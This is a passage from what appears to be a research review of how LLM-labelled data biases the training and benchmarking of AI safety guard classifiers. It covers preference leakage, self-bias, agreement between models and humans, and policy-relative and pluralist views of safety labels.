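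Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that no system can score higher than whatever wrote the answer key, which would get a perfect score if it were evaluated. If a system finds a relevant document that is missing from the key, the find counts as an error. Soboroff concludes that a new and better model will score below the old model that wrote the key. This matches the case in the formula above where a flawless guard scores only 1 − e. On a guard benchmark labelled by GPT-4, a better guard would lose points each time it was right and GPT-4's label was wrong.

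Soboroff acknowledges that the ceiling also applies to human answer keys, and he regards "super-human" scores on such benchmarks as measurement error. Preferring human labels also requires believing that human judgment is the right target. That is easy to accept for search, where a document is relevant if it helps the person who asked, but it is less obvious for safety. Whether a text would help someone make a dangerous chemical is partly a question of fact, and an annotator without training in chemistry may well get it wrong.

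Soboroff does allow a model to write the answer key if it has more information about relevance than the systems under test, for instance because its developers fine-tuned it on human judgments for the same queries. He also sees promise in having a model look for assessors' mistakes, much as GPT-4 did for WildGuardTest. But he warns against simply asking assessors whether they meant the other answer, because people tend to trust computers more than they should. Such misplaced trust would be another way for a labelling model's errors to enter human labels.

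### What happened at TREC

The organisers of TREC 2024 had both people and an automatic tool called UMBRELA judge the same systems. The two rankings of 75 systems were similar overall, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. (Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.) Clarke and Dietz (2024) point out in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that this figure is partly due to very weak systems, which any judge can spot. Among the 20 best systems, tau was 0.51, so people and UMBRELA disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in four.

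Automatic judging ranked one entry 5th, while people ranked it 28th. Clarke's team had designed the entry to exploit automatic judging, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how often ordinary entries benefit from it. People judged only 27 queries, so some of the differences in rank may be noise.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every search system using the judge. They re-ordered each system's results by UMBRELA's labels and scored the new lists with the same labels. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. With human labels, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Across the top 60 systems, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means the two rankings were closer to opposite than to identical.

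However, the systems scored better against the human labels after the re-ordering. UMBRELA was a good component for a search engine, but it stopped being a useful judge once every engine contained it. Similarly, training on a strong model's labels may be an excellent way to build a guard, even though the guard's score against that model's labels is a poor measure of its quality.

### Bias without an identical model

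In that simulation the judge and the component were the same tool. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) examined a looser connection between the two. The researchers used Google's Gemini models to judge rankings produced by Gemini and by T5 models, an older Google design. For comparison, they sorted the same documents by their human labels to get the best possible order according to those labels.

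On the 2019 TREC data, this human-based ranking scored 0.892 with human judgments, and the best model-based ranking scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the human-based ranking fell to 0.864 and the best model-based one rose to 0.947. Under Gemini, every model-based ranking, including those from T5, scored higher than the human-based one.

Balog and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth and call this a bias. Their design can't establish that the people were right, because the human-based ranking was bound to win when they scored it with the labels they had used to build it. Under each set of labels, the top rankings came from the same kind of source as the labels, human or model, as the agreement view predicts. They found no sign that the judge favoured text which a model had rewritten, so the effect seems to come from how models judge relevance and not from a preference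 for model-written text.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why models might share errors: they tend to be more generous than human assessors. Four small open models from different developers judged whether passages were relevant. Depending on the model and dataset, they were more generous than the assessors on 19% to 45% of passages and stricter on only 2% to 11%. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so confidence would be a poor way to find bad labels.

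Two models that make the same kind of error will be wrong on the same items more often than if their errors were independent. For example, two models might each wrongly accept 40% of irrelevant passages and make no other mistakes, on a test where half the passages are irrelevant. Each is then wrong on 20% of the test. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the test. Instead, both are wrong on 8%, even if each model's errors fall at random among the irrelevant passages. A guard and a labelling model that were both too cautious would share errors in the same way, even if they had no common ancestor.

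Circularity also remains an open question in search evaluation. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) released 42 sets of model-generated relevance labels for a single test collection, partly so that others could study risks like this.

### Preference leakage

The search studies mostly concern models that judge and rank, but many guards also involve distillation. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines distillation for chat models. It defines preference leakage as the inflation of a student model's scores when the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other through training, or they may belong to the same family.

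In the main experiment, Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They started from versions without instruction tuning so that the students would not already have habits from another chat model. The students then answered open-ended requests from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers judged pairs of students against each other.

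The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under both teachers. If each teacher gave its own student 62% of the wins, and the other teacher gave that student 38%, the average would be 50% and the score 24%. The score is relative to the average, so 24% here would mean that the student's win rate under its own teacher was 12 percentage points above its average.

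With Mistral students, the score averaged over the two benchmarks was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students gave a similar pattern. The score near zero may mean that neither judge favoured its own student. It may also mean that GPT-4o and Llama have such similar preferences that each favoured both students equally, since a score based on the difference between two judges can't detect a bias they share.

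Li and colleagues next varied how closely the judge and the data generator were related, using GPT-4o, Gemini and their relatives with Mistral students.

| Who generated the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
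| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

An intermediate model hardly weakened the effect. If this held for guards, a labelling model could influence datasets it didn't label, through other models trained on its labels. But in the last row, data from GPT-4o gave its student little advantage when the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, so a shared brand name is weak evidence of shared bias. When the researchers diluted one teacher's answers with text from people or other models, the score fell roughly in proportion, with no clear safe level.

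Most of these scores are not checked against an outside standard of quality, so a teacher might have good reasons to rate its student highly. Li and colleagues separately collected human verdicts on pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 sometimes chose its student's answer when people had preferred the other one, and sometimes chose the other answer when people had preferred the student's. The first error rate was 17.8 points higher than the second. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

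These experiments tested written answers, so applying their results to guards is an inference. Part of the effect clearly came from style, because the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic features. A guard outputs only a word or two, which has no style for a judge to favour.

In one of the training methods, the students learned from the teachers' verdicts on which of two answers was better, instead of copying the teachers' answers. Leakage was 5.2% with this method, compared with 23.6% with copying. Guards also learn from verdicts, so the smaller figure may be the better guide for them, although these students, unlike guards, wrote prose that the judges compared. However, leakage was stronger on subjective questions than on those with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and many safety decisions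 are closer to the subjective kind.

### Models on benchmarks they wrote themselves

Related experiments leave out the student model and test a model on data it wrote itself. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, did this for translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 source texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote each set graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average across four languages translated into English.

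To see whether this came from the texts or the grading, Xu and colleagues replaced the model graders with an independent translation metric. Each model still did somewhat better on its own texts than on the others'. They measured bias as the number of rank positions a model gains on its own test compared with its rivals' tests. With three models competing, Claude gained 0.09 positions from the texts alone and 0.55 when it also did the grading. Gemini went from 0.12 to 0.26 and GPT-4.1 from 0.24 to 0.29.

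The source languages were Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo, in which the models write less fluently and tend to repeat themselves. Their bias was much smaller when they translated from English into Aymara or Bemba. In a separate test with English chat prompts, the bias was almost zero for Gemini and Claude and about 0.2 positions for GPT-4.1. Most guard benchmarks are in English, so the large figures probably overstate the risk for them, but they are a reason to be cautious about model-written tests in less common languages. The study uses the opinion of two rival models as the baseline for measuring bias, and those models may have biases of their own.

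The closest parallel to guards comes from a study of questions with right and wrong answers. In *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models each generated a benchmark in mathematics and another in language understanding, then took all the tests. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group on the same test. They defined self-bias as a model's ratio on its own benchmark minus its ratio on a human-made one. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference group averaged 70%, a self-bias of 0.103 would equal about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

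To find the cause of this self-bias, Yuan and colleagues kept the human-written questions but replaced the human answers with each model's own, so that a model could gain only by repeating its mistakes. This alone produced a bias of 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. Models also gained a little from questions in their own wording and on topics that suited them. The researchers attribute 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to repeated wrong answers. Those shares are rough, because the three effects add up to more than the total. Some models had probably seen the human-made benchmarks in training, which would make their self-bias look smaller than it is.

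Repeated wrong answers are the c in the accuracy formula, and they need no style or prose to have an effect. Yuan and colleagues also prove that, averaged over a group of models, self-labelling can't lower measured accuracy. Suppose that model i gives answer y to a question with probability pᵢ(y). If the model supplies both the label and the prediction, in separate attempts, they match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)², summed over the possible answers. If models i and j supply one each, the probability is Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). The average of the first quantity over all models, minus the average of the second over all pairs, is

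½ × the average over all pairs of Σ [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so self-labelling gives at least as much agreement as labelling by a random member of the group, and more unless all the models answer alike. The proof doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so it applies to "safe" and "unsafe" as well as to answers in mathematics.

The algebra assumes that the same model labels the data and acts as the guard, whereas a guard is usually a student of the labelling model, often with a different base model and some human-labelled data in its training. Students can also be more accurate than their teachers, so they don't copy every mistake. The algebra shows that shared errors would inflate a guard's score, but none of these experiments measured how many errors real guards share with the models that labelled their data.

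## The view that model labels are close enough to human ones

Developers who use labelling models can answer the argument about shared errors by pointing out that a guard can't share many errors with labels that contain few. In the accuracy formula, a score is too high by 2c − e, where c is the rate of shared errors and e is the labels' error rate. Because c can't exceed e, the score is too high by at most e. If a labelling model got 2% of items wrong, even a guard that copied it perfectly would score only 2 points too high. Their answer therefore depends on how often labelling models are wrong, which developers usually estimate by comparing a sample of model labels with human ones.

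### Why developers prefer labelling models

The most obvious reason to use model labels is cost. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a relevance label from GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as one from a typical crowd worker and 1/160 as much as one from a Microsoft employee. Safety datasets are large enough for this to matter. At one item a minute, a person would need about ten working years to label as many samples as are in Qwen3Guard's training set.

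Another reason is consistency. The Qwen team complains that safety datasets follow different policies, so the same label can mean different things in different datasets. A labelling model can apply one long policy to all of them. People struggle to label consistently even with short instructions. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which assessors who labelled the same document twice gave it the same label only 52% of the time.

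Using models to label data also spares people from reading disturbing text. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten chat models in 12 South Asian languages on subjects such as caste, religion and violence. GPT-4o judged all 60,000 responses, and 18 bilingual annotators judged 3,000 of them. Not having to read the other 57,000 was the annotators' biggest protection, though the researchers also warned them about the content, limited their workloads and let them skip items.

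Finally, models can cover harms and languages for which human-labelled data is scarce. Qwen3Guard, for example, supports 119 languages and dialects, and it would be very hard to find annotators for each one who also knew Qwen's policy well.

### What the developers' own checks found

These advantages would matter little if the labels were poor. The developers' central claim is that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and several have tested it.

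Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 score the reasoning and final answers of 15 models on twenty safety principles. They compared the two judges with three people on 80 texts. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, built GuardSet, a collection of more than 208,000 prompts. They converted the source datasets' labels into "harmful" or "harmless", had DeepSeek-R1 write an explanation for each label, and used GPT-4o-mini to remove inconsistent items. A doctoral student and an undergraduate in computer science then reviewed 128 items.

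| Developers | Source of the labels | Items checked | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 500 | 92% on prompt harm, 82% on response harm, 95% on refusal | Kappa 0.55, 0.50 and 0.72 (on the test set) |
| Qwen | Votes of several Qwen models | Not stated | F1 above 0.9 | None given |
| Li, Hou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 | 80 | Kappa 0.708 on reasoning, 0.741 on answers | Kappa 0.623 and 0.683 |
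| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o | 3,000 | Kappa about 0.64 | Kappa 0.67 |
| Huang and colleagues | Source datasets | 128 | Annotators accepted 128 and 127 | None given |

The WildGuard row mixes percentages with kappas, so they need converting before they can be compared. About 46% of the test prompts are harmful, and at that rate a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of prompts. GPT-4 was compared with the majority vote of three people, which is easier to match than one person's labels because individual mistakes affect it less. A fourth annotator would have matched the majority on between 78% and 84% of prompts, depending on how far people's errors cluster on the same hard items. GPT-4 matched it on 92%. This comparison favours the developers, though it is rough because the 500 audited items came from the training data and not the test set.

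The 82% agreement rate for response harm is less reassuring. If it held for all 35,642 synthetic prompt-response pairs in the training set, most annotators would dispute about 6,400 of the response labels.

In *Chain of Risk*, the judges agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that the judges were more accurate. If each person's verdict is a common view plus some individual variation, a consistent rater close to the common view will match each person better than two people match each other. The judges also agreed with each other hardly more than they agreed with people (kappa 0.717 on reasoning and 0.748 on answers). This counts in the developers' favour, because two models that share many errors people don't make should agree with each other noticeably more than with people. With only 80 texts, though, a small effect would be easy to miss.

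### Bing's comparison with real searchers

These checks can't establish which is right when a model and an annotator disagree. Microsoft has a way to do that for Bing, because the person who made a search knows what they were looking for. It collected judgements of search results from employees, contractors and members of the public who had made the searches themselves. At the time of the report, it had about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, from about fifty countries. A labeller's accuracy is how often it prefers the same result as the searcher.

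By this measure, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, compared with 24% for employees and 19% for the best-trained crowd workers. Thomas and colleagues caution that the comparison depends on Microsoft's own contracts and training. They also report that when Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking system on GPT-4's labels, relevance improved in one step by about as much as it normally would in six months.

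This is the best evidence that a model can label better than the people companies usually hire to do it. It is harder to apply to safety, where nobody is in the searcher's position. The closest equivalent would be a ruling from whoever wrote the safety policy, but developers mostly compare their models with hired annotators, the kind of third party that GPT-4 outperformed at Bing. Some of the disagreements in the table may therefore be the annotators' mistakes, and high agreement can't rule out mistakes that annotators and models share.

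### What a small sample can rule out

One of the two GuardSet annotators found nothing wrong in 128 items. If a share p of all labels is wrong, a random sample of 128 will contain no wrong labels with probability (1 − p)¹²⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%. The annotator's result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 2.3%, or about 4,800 wrong labels in a dataset of 208,000. The other annotator rejected one item, which raises the limit to about 3.7%. An annotator would have to check 299 random items and find no errors to bring the limit below 1%.

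An error rate of 2.3% may be acceptable in training data, but it is more of a problem in a benchmark. Wrong labels raise the measured score of a guard that makes the same errors and lower the score of a guard that doesn't. In the worst case, wrong labels on 2.3% of items could change the gap in measured accuracy between two guards by 4.6 points. Developers often report smaller gaps. For example, the average F1 of the three sizes of Qwen3Guard on English prompts ranges from 88.1 to 90.0.

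The overall error rate also depends on what is in the sample. About 82,000 of the 200,314 prompts in GuardSet's training portion (41%) come from ordinary collections, such as school mathematics, trivia and programming tasks. A random sample of 128 would include about 53 of these, and hardly anyone would dispute that they are harmless. Privacy prompts make up only 2% of the training portion, so the sample would include two or three. By the same calculation, finding no errors in three prompts would rule out only error rates above 63%. Developers value labelling models partly because they can cover rare harms, but developers can learn almost nothing about the labels for those harms from a small random check.

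A check can also be smaller than it appears. Li, Hou and colleagues count 1,600 scores, but these come from only 80 texts, each scored on twenty principles. The scores are not independent, since someone who misreads a text may misjudge it on several principles at once. WildGuard's audit of 500 items is more informative, and its 82% for response harm has a margin of error of about 3 points. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's sample is the largest, but they spread it across 12 languages and nine categories of harm, which leaves an average of 28 responses for each of the 108 combinations.

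### Borderline items

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators varied by type of prompt and by language, which the average hides. Kappa was 0.71 on prompts asking for harmful instructions, 0.59 on misinformation and conspiracy theories, and 0.56 on prompts designed to be tricky or ambiguous. Across languages, it ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali.

They also checked 400 responses for errors and found 33 unsafe ones marked safe and 15 harmless ones marked unsafe. These are 8.25% and 3.8% of the sample, but the share of unsafe responses that were missed is probably much higher, because most responses are safe. GPT-4o marked 18.7% of all responses unsafe. At that rate, it would have marked about 75 of the 400 unsafe, about 60 of them correctly. Adding the 33 it missed gives about 93 unsafe responses, so it would have missed about 35% of them. This is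 only an estimate, because the share marked unsafe may have been different in the sample than in the full set.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri reply that many of the disagreements were near misses, such as "ambiguous" versus "unsafe". When they gave partial credit for these, the average kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.67, and kappa in the misinformation category rose from 0.59 to 0.71. This supports their explanation in the misinformation category, but the same adjustment lowered kappa from 0.66 to 0.61 on hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.63 on harmless control prompts. In those two categories, disagreements were more often between labels far apart on the scale.

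A high overall agreement rate can hide low agreement on unclear prompts. For example, 92% agreement could mean 99% on the four-fifths of prompts that are clear and 64% on the rest. Guards rarely differ on clear prompts, so their ranking would depend mostly on the prompts with the least reliable labels.

Qwen's "controversial" label is a sensible way to handle real disagreement over such items. However, Qwen measured its F1 of above 0.9 before it created most of the controversial labels, so that figure is weak evidence of label quality on the borderline items in the final training set. Qwen also acknowledges that the data still contained labelling errors before the distillation step.

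### Annotators who see the label first

A check is weaker if the annotators know the model's label. The GuardSet annotators had to judge whether each label was correct and whether the explanation fitted it, so they must have seen the label and the explanation.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Some workers saw a label suggested by a language model and could accept or change it. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident, and their labels shifted towards the model's. When the researchers used these assisted labels to score the model, its F1 on some labels was up to 0.56 higher than with unassisted workers' labels.

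A model's suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labeled the topics in transcripts. Their labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. The researchers concluded that the suggestions had anchored the experts' judgment.

A model's suggestion may help people notice something they had overlooked, so the assisted labels may well be better for some items. But they would still be a poor test of the model, because its own output helped to produce them. For example, if reviewers notice only half of the wrong labels they see, finding no errors in a sample of 128 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4.6%, instead of 2.3%.

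Two of the checks avoid this weakness. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's annotators worked in a spreadsheet that showed the prompt and the response but not GPT-4o's verdict. For WildGuard's audit, Rao and colleagues had people label the 500 items by the same procedure as the test set, with three annotators working independently. These two checks are better evidence for the developers' view than GuardSet's near-perfect score, although their agreement figures are lower.

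### From the checked sample to new data

Each of these samples came from the developers' own data, and the results may not hold elsewhere, partly because the share of unsafe items varies. For example, a hypothetical judge might catch 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones. On a sample that is half unsafe, 96% of its flags would be correct and its kappa against the truth would be 0.77. For the same judge on data with 1% unsafe items, only 21% of flags would be correct and kappa would be 0.32.

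Li, Hou and colleagues balanced their 80 texts across different kinds of failure, but such failures are rare in their full data. For 13 of the 15 models, unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer made up less than 1% of outputs. The kappas from this sample may therefore overstate how reliable the judges' flags are on the full data.

Agreement also depends on how the developer words the instructions. Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 3,000 documents from a public search collection, using 42 paraphrases of one prompt. Its kappa with the official assessors ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and the researchers saw no obvious reason why some versions did better. For comparison, they calculated a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors in an older study. A developer who checks one prompt learns how well that wording works with that model, and would need to check again after changing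 either.

Thomas and colleagues partly answer this. They split the 3,000 documents in half at random 1,000 times, and each time picked the paraphrase that did best on one half. In 989 cases, that paraphrase also beat the original prompt on the other half. Choosing a prompt by its agreement with people is therefore fairly safe for new items from the same collection, but the experiment didn't test whether the choice carries over to a different one.

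The developers' best reply is to keep checking the model's labels. Every week, trained assessors at Bing relabel a sample of items the model recently labelled, and a team investigates any change in how often the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and when they occur, the team finds in favour of the model as often as the assessors. The guard developers above describe single rounds of checking, which can't detect changes in the rate of disagreement.

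Thomas and colleagues also accept that a search engine tuned to a model's labels may learn that model's quirks instead of becoming more useful. They saw no sign of this at Bing, since the model's labels were closer to searchers' preferences than hired assessors' labels were. They add that learning the model's quirks may matter less when the aim is to make a cheaper copy of it. That is a reasonable defence of training guards on model labels, but not of testing them on those labels. Even real searchers' verdicts became less useful as a test once models matched them closely, and Microsoft had to collect harder examples to tell good labellers apart. Thomas and colleagues warn that open datasets have no equivalent way to keep up.

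## The view that a score can only measure conformity to a policy

The argument about shared errors and the developers' reply to it both depend on each item having a correct label. Some people who build guards doubt that every item has one. They think "unsafe" means nothing until someone has written down what it covers, so a benchmark can only measure how closely a guard follows a given policy. Pluralists go further and deny that one standard can represent everyone's views, because people disagree about harm for reasons other than carelessness.

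### Safety relative to a policy

Rao and colleagues concede that safety researchers have to commit to some list of harmful categories, that others may prefer a different list, and that a guard built on a different list may score lower on their benchmark, WildGuardTest, as a result. They say much the same about their definition of a refusal. A low score can therefore mean that a guard performs poorly or that its developer built it to enforce a different policy.

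Qwen found signs of such differences across public benchmarks. WildGuard fits the Aegis labels well but flags too much by the standard of the OpenAI Moderation set. The mismatches are larger for prompts than for responses, which Qwen suggests is because benchmarks treat borderline prompts differently. Some follow a "trust-but-verify" approach and pass these prompts on the assumption that the chat model will answer them safely. Others "prevent at source" and stop the prompts before the chat model sees them. Both approaches are reasonable, since a company that also screens its model's replies can use the first, while one that screens only prompts may need the second.

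*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image guards, criticises treating safety as an intrinsic property of an image, since one product may allow an image that another blocks. Its benchmark has 2,000 cases, made by pairing each of 265 images with an average of about 7.5 policies. A guard that gives an image the same verdict under every policy can't do well on it.

### Guards that take the policy as input

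OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard around this idea. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional safety classifier is not given the safety policy and has to infer the rules from examples that people labelled under it. The gpt-oss-safeguard models receive both the policy and the text, and reason about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. Operators can therefore change the policy without retraining the model. The policy need not concern safety. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. An executive at ROOST, an organisation that helped test the models, calls the design "bring your own policies and definitions of harm".

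OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgements about how a policy applied. It tests the public models in a similar way. In the main test, which OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes, a model receives several policies at once and counts as accurate on a text only if it matches the reference labels for all of them. The larger model managed this on 46.3% of texts, the smaller one on 43.6% and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. These figures look worse than they are. With five policies and independent errors, a guard that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right on only about 47% of texts. (OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.)

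OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone. One explanation is that the model reads the policy imperfectly. Another is that the labels reflect unwritten decisions about cases the policy leaves open. If so, even a model that followed the policy perfectly wouldn't reproduce the labels.

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) aim for a safety evaluator that is "strictly faithful to explicit governance definitions". Their system retrieves the policy passages relevant to a chatbot's reply. One model then argues that the reply is dangerous, another defends it, and a third acts as judge. To show that the system follows whatever policy it receives, they replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and had it classify 100 edits. It got 90% right, the same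 as the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. The ordinary model that OpenAI turned into that guard got 86%, but a four-point gap on 100 edits could easily be chance.

CourtGuard's scoring is less closely tied to the policy than its stated aim implies. The judge scores each reply from 1 to 3 for rule breaches and from 1 to 3 for practical threat, meaning how plausibly the reply could lead to real harm. A total of 5 or 6 is unsafe, 4 is borderline and anything lower is safe. A reply that plainly breaks a rule but could hardly hurt anyone scores 3 + 1, which is borderline. The judge's opinion about harm, which need not come from the policy, can thus change the verdict.

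### Disagreement that is not error

Pluralists object that keeping only the majority's label treats the minority as mistaken. The best-known evidence comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which has far more ratings per item than is usual. For the dataset, 123 Americans each judged a chatbot's last reply in 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke it. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

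In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. Only the experts said "unsafe" on 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did on 4%. These figures fit the conformity view that the experts, who write the guidelines for raters, know the policy better and that the crowd missed violations. They also fit the pluralist view that the crowd tolerates more and is entitled to. Part of the gap may come from the definition of "unsafe", since a rater's label was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, including some about political opinions and product endorsements.

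The number of raters can strongly affect the label on a contested item. Suppose 40% of people find a reply unsafe. A panel of three people drawn at random would call it unsafe by majority about 35% of the time, so the benchmark's label depends on who was on the panel. A panel of 104 would almost always call it safe, which makes the label stable but leaves out the 40% who disagree. In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) propose recording this disagreement by computing the entropy of the annotators' labels, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when they split evenly. They flag high-entropy items as ethically uncertain.

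A split vote can have several causes, however. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three:

- Annotators may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging a whole conversation when the instructions asked about the reply. The remedy is better training and quality control.
- The policy may be ambiguous. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't say whether a teacher may quote some. The remedy is a clearer policy.
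- Annotators may hold different values, in which case someone has to decide how to accommodate them.

A majority vote treats all three alike. To tell them apart, Oesterling and colleagues fit a small, readable model to each annotator's labels. From a list of 483 concepts, the model picks out those that the annotator seems to treat as grounds for "unsafe", and it predicts "safe" for any text that contains none of them. The models predicted the labels of AI annotators with more than 80% accuracy. But GPT-4o helped compile the list, so a concern it missed can't appear in any annotator's inferred policy. Oesterling and colleagues also admit that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Aroyo and colleagues likewise say they can't yet reliably separate sincere disagreement from noise in DICES.

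In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in values between social groups. They had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rate 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts. Agreement was low, with a chance-corrected reliability of 0.24, but this exaggerates ordinary disagreement because they had chosen images on which earlier raters were split. The average differences between groups were modest. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. Age made almost no difference.

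So most of the disagreement is probably between individuals within these groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier studies in which raters' moral values and personal rating habits predicted safety labels better than demographics did. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found disagreement among mental-health experts too, and attributed it to their different professional frameworks and norms. These findings support the pluralists' basic claim but make their usual remedy, a demographically balanced panel, look less sufficient.

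The images that showed bias or stereotypes are a better argument for such a panel. Rastogi and colleagues compared their diverse raters with people trained in a safety policy and with two guards, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The majority of the policy-trained raters and both guards rated the same 307 of the 450 bias images (68%) as safe, and each missed many that the diverse raters found harmful. A benchmark labelled by the policy-trained raters would have counted the guards' "safe" verdicts on those 307 images as correct. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the policy-trained raters' backgrounds, so they can't say whether the training or the backgrounds explain the difference.

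Pluralism does not justify using labels from a single model, which discard even more information than a majority vote. A model also cannot easily stand in for many people. When Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of a given group would, its rank correlation with that group's ratings averaged 0.23, compared with 0.02 when they gave it no demographic information. A larger model might do better. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) argues that safety is pluralistic, but its raters are three language models. Their ratings show how those models respond to descriptions of people, which may differ from how those people would respond.

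### The policy, a reading of it, and the harm

A guard's score may track the written policy, one model's reading of that policy, or the harm that the policy is meant to prevent. These often coincide, but they can differ even on an ordinary prompt. For example, suppose the policy is to flag requests for help entering a building without permission, and a user asks, "How do I open a back door without the key?"

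The written policy doesn't settle this case, because the user hasn't said whose door it is, so the label depends on how the labelling model handles the missing information. It might label the prompt unsafe because the user doesn't mention permission. If a guard and a benchmark both relied on that model's labels, they would agree that the prompt is unsafe. But the harm in question is burglary, and nearly everyone who asks this is locked out of their own home.

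The developer could add an instruction to assume permission unless something suggests otherwise. The written policy would then clearly allow the prompt, and "unsafe" would be a misreading. Or the developer could broaden the rule to cover all advice on opening locks without a key. Then "unsafe" would conform to the policy, even though that label would not prevent a burglary.

Experiments show that a model's reading of a policy can differ greatly from the policy itself. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave models a list of rules and a text that broke one or more of them. They then deleted only the broken rules, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to follow supplied policies, did so in only 36%. When the researchers deleted the whole list, the models called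 nearly everything safe. The models evidently responded to the presence of rules, but often not to their content. Shuffling the list also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Some of the flags that remained after the deletion may have been right, if another rule on the list covered the same text, but overlapping rules can't explain the effect of shuffling.

*SingGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Seven models correctly classified items that are safe by default 89% to 95% of the time when the supplied policy allowed them, but 38% to 57% of the time when it prohibited them. A developer who has a model like these apply an unusually strict policy will therefore get labels that partly follow the model's default standard of safety.

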